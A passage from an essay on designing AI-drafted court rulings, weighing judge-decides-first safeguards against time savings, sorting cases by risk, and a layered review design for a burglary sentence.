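These figures probably understate how much time judges would lose by deciding first. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray whether she sees the AI's answer before or after, but much of the time a full draft could save a judge comes from not reading the whole file. Suppose a judge normally takes an hour on a ruling, with 25 minutes for reading, 5 for choosing the outcome and 30 for writing. With a full draft and a quick look at the file, she finishes in 15 minutes. If she decides first, she still needs 30 minutes to read and choose, plus 5 for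 her note and 10 to check the draft, so she saves 15 minutes instead of 45.

The objection is therefore correct for a court that applies the strict design to everything. But some of the lost savings would have come from the judge spending less time reading the evidence, and a drafting limit was never meant to save that time.

Critics can also argue that ordinary review works better than its reputation suggests. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI as a wrong one from a human. This is evidence that people do not always defer to machines. However, a second reader can see the whole image, and final accuracy was lower when AI read first.

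A better reply to the objection is that cases differ in how much protection they need. When nobody disputes the facts and a rule fixes the result, a draft has little room to influence the outcome, and the main danger is a mistake that linked quotations could expose. Suppose 70 cases in 100 are like this, and that any case would take an hour without AI. With a full draft, each of the 70 takes 15 minutes. In the other 30, the judge decides first, and each takes 45 minutes. The court then spends 40 hours on the 100 cases instead of 100. Using full drafts in every case would take 25 hours, so the mixed system keeps 80% of the possible savings.

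Sorting the cases is the difficult part, because a close case can look easy at first and a judge with a heavy caseload has an incentive to call it easy. The court should sort by features a clerk can check, such as whether anyone has contested the claim, whether the law lets the judge choose the amount awarded or the sentence, and whether someone could lose their home or their liberty.

An uncontested claim can also be wrong. The Los Angeles audit found serious defects in some debt cases that no defendant had contested. Uncontested cases need less protection from a persuasive draft than contested ones, but their facts need at least as much checking. A court could send a random sample of them through the slow process and compare the results. If the slow process changed many outcomes, the court would know it was sorting cases badly.

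The burglary would go through the slow process under any sensible sorting rule, because the law gives the judge a range of sentences and the man could go to prison. A cautious court could combine several designs. The judge would read the file with highlighting and write "18 months" in her note with her reasons and the strongest point against them. In a new session, a model that hasn't seen the note would then give her the best arguments for a longer and a shorter term, without figures. She would get a draft only after that, with links to the evidence and a blank for the sentence.
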